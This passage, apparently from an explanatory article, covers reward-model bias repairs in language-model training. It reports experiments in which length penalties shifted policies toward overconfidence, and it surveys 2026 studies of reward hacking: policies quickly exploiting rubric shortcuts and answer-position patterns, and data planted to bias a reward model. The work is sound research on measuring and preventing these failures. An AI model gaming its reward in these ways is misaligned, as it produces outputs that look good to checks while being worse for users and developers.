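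All four rows use the same reward model, repair and audit set, and the true quality of each audit response does not change between rows, so any score computed from them must also be the same. Rewriting tests would not distinguish the rows either, because they would give the same results for the same reward model. They measure what the reward model rewards, but the outcome of optimisation also depends on what the policy tends to write.

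Confidence falls in the two rows where it changes. This is an odd illustration of optimisation pressure moving to another cue, but reversing the sign of the correlation would make confidence rise by 0.5 without changing the labels.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It does not apply when the audit responses come from the reference policy and the auditor knows $\beta$, because weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ then predicts the averages after training. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

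Audit scores do give some indication of how optimisation will turn out. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews a 2025 study in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. A developer can reasonably use accuracy to discard poor reward models, but it predicts these results too weakly to certify a repair.

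### What preference data can't supply

To remove only a feature's unwarranted credit, a developer would need to know the feature's direct effect on true quality with the other features held fixed. An appendix on causal identification explains that preference data do not provide this, because comparisons only partly determine the causal graph behind the true reward.

A developer could use associations alone to separate features that cause quality from spurious cues if the data had enough overlap, satisfied faithfulness and had no hidden common causes. Otherwise, the developer needs interventions or extra assumptions. RRM adds the assumption that a response written for another prompt always loses.

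Subtracting the whole association between length and the score would also remove any credit that length deserves. A rewriting test can measure how much length raises the reward model's score, but finding out how much it should raise the score requires having people judge the edited responses or comparing them with reference answers.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-V2-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback.

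They then measured accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question and states how confident it is. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
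| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but the model grew more confident and was wrong more often. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

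The runs differed only in the penalty, and training without it did not change accuracy or confidence. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, but the size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52.

The evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. The proposed mechanism is plausible, because hedging takes up words and Skywork-V2-8B already penalises hedging. But the researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or count refusals. Training for brevity may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer in its own words, which would be closer to overcorrection.

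This reward model may also not have needed a length penalty. Training without one lengthened responses by only 12 tokens on average, though a limit of 256 tokens per response during training may have kept them short. The experiment is best read as a warning about adding a penalty without first measuring a fault.

### Two published repairs under best-of-N

A second experiment tested two existing repairs for length bias. One is the linear edit that Fein and colleagues apply to a reward model's internal representation. The other is a 2025 calibration method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it.

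Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small Llama model and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without each repair. On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses. But among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

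Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the second figure is the relevant one. Suppose some prompts call for answers that are 200 words longer, and all the answers to those prompts score 2 points higher, but length makes no difference within a prompt. A curve fitted to the pooled data would show scores rising by up to 1 point per 100 words. Subtracting that curve from the scores would penalise length within every prompt, where there had been no bias.

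The table shows the within-prompt correlation and a length-adjusted win rate against the responses the unrepaired model selected. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, no repair | Correlation, linear edit | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, linear edit | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
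| Skywork-V2-8B, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration reversed the preference for length in all three Skywork models and significantly lowered the win rate for two of the five reward models. It cut the AllenAI model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. The linear edit moved every AlpacaEval correlation towards zero and improved four of the five win rates. For the AllenAI model, however, it produced the worst result in the table, even though the remaining correlation was almost zero.

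Most of the differences in win rate are small. The researchers used the calibration only at its default strength, although it is adjustable. Three of them had helped create the linear edit. They also didn't measure any untargeted features in this experiment, so the losses could be due to either overcorrection or substitution.

### Length and sycophancy

A length repair is especially likely to affect features that correlate with length in the policy's writing. To see whether sycophancy is one of them, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They kept only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

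Responses that a language model labelled as endorsing the author's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The eight models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and whether that verdict sided with the author was not reliably linked to the length of the full response.

The first result suggests that a length penalty could encourage endorsement, because agreeing with someone takes less explanation than disagreeing. That result is only a correlation, and the training experiment found no significant change in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Earlier work suggests the opposite effect. Mohammad Beigi and colleagues reported in 2026 that a policy trained to exploit a preference for long responses also became more sycophantic. Developers can't assume sycophancy will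 rise or fall, so they should measure it after any change to the reward for length.

### Whether a measured bias reaches the policy

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the theorems, but several other experiments in 2026 give evidence about how well a bias in the reward predicts what a policy learns.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted training data that taught a reward model to prefer a particular kind of response when a marked document was present. The reward model's bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the trained policy shifted towards that kind of response by only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper attributes the gap to the KL penalty. The policy's shift was about 17% of the reward model's bias on the first dataset and 23% on the second, but these percentages are specific to this set-up because the bias is a difference in reward and would change with the scale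 of the scores.

Other policies exploited biases quickly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards based on written criteria. In almost every run, the rewarded shortcut became at least 40% more common within about 100 steps of its first appearance. The exception was a run that rewarded a strict format. When the researchers asked the same small model for that format directly, it succeeded only 66% of the time, whereas it had high success rates when asked for the certain words, tone and self-praise that other runs rewarded. The researchers suggest that a policy is slow to exploit a bias if the rewarded text is hard for it to produce. For the same reason, a policy may never produce some features that an automated search finds, such as triple spaces.

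The choice of language model matters too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained various models on mathematics questions with a pattern in the answer positions that favoured option A. Many of the models then chose A too often on a test with randomised positions, and their accuracy fell. The strength of this bias and the time it took to appear varied widely between models. The fact that one policy ignores a bias is therefore weak evidence that another will.

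### What published repairs have measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a mitigation succeeded by their definition. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the best-of-N experiment above. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track a stated set of features that the repair did not target. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality.

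Although measurements are missing, many of the repairs may work well. Crome, for instance, raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 59.9%, from 52.4% with an ordinary reward model. Its developers also checked response length and refusals of harmless requests, and found that refusals rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points in a best-of-N test. None of the 30 papers measured the confidence stated in the trained policy's responses, which is the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

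*BiasReducer* (2026) tests an edited reward model with both best-of-N and GRPO, using two policies from different families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It reports less verbosity and sycophancy with no loss of quality.

### A procedure for the final check

1. List the features that might change, and decide which direction would be harmful for each. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Formatting, hedging, refusals and any biases from an automated search are also worth including.
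2. Choose at least two reference policies from different families, including the one that the developer plans to train.
3. Optimise each policy against the original reward model and against the repaired one, with the same settings. Use best-of-N or short training runs, and repeat training runs with several random seeds.
4. Measure every listed feature and the true quality of the resulting responses, on prompts that played no part in the repair.
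5. Compare the two versions for each policy separately, with confidence intervals, and assign one of the six outcomes.
6. If quality has fallen, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.
7. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair. If it has changed, rescale the repaired scores to the original spread and train again.

Best-of-N takes less compute than training because both reward models can score the same responses. However, a rare feature may not appear among those responses, so best-of-N may miss a habit that training would gradually reinforce. It also picks the same response if every score is halved, so it can't detect a problem with the scale of the scores. A developer should therefore follow a good best-of-N result with at least a short training run.

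In step 6, an improvement at partial strength means the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature may carry real information about quality, or it may only correlate with quality in that policy's writing. The last row of the four-policy example shows the second case, where length had no effect on quality but even a small correction would have reduced accuracy.

The number of responses limits how small a change step 5 can detect. With 500 independent responses from each policy and a feature that occurs in about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, so a smaller rise could go unnoticed. Testing many features also raises the risk of false alarms, so the developer should confirm any apparent change with a repeat run on new prompts.

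Averages can also hide a change. If half the responses become more flattering and half more curt, average flattery may stay the same. Plotting the distribution, or splitting the results by topic, would expose this.

Even if a developer follows these steps carefully, a good result supports only the conclusion that the repair caused no detectable substitution among the listed features, for the policies and prompts tested.

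The developer should measure true quality separately from the reward model, because a judge that follows the same criteria is likely to approve whatever the policy has learned to exploit. Reference answers work for factual questions, but the model should have to write its own answers, since the multiple-choice MMLU test did not show the damage that appeared on TriviaQA. For advice, essays and other open-ended tasks, people should compare the responses without knowing which reward model was used to train the policy, though they may share the bias that the repair was meant to remove.
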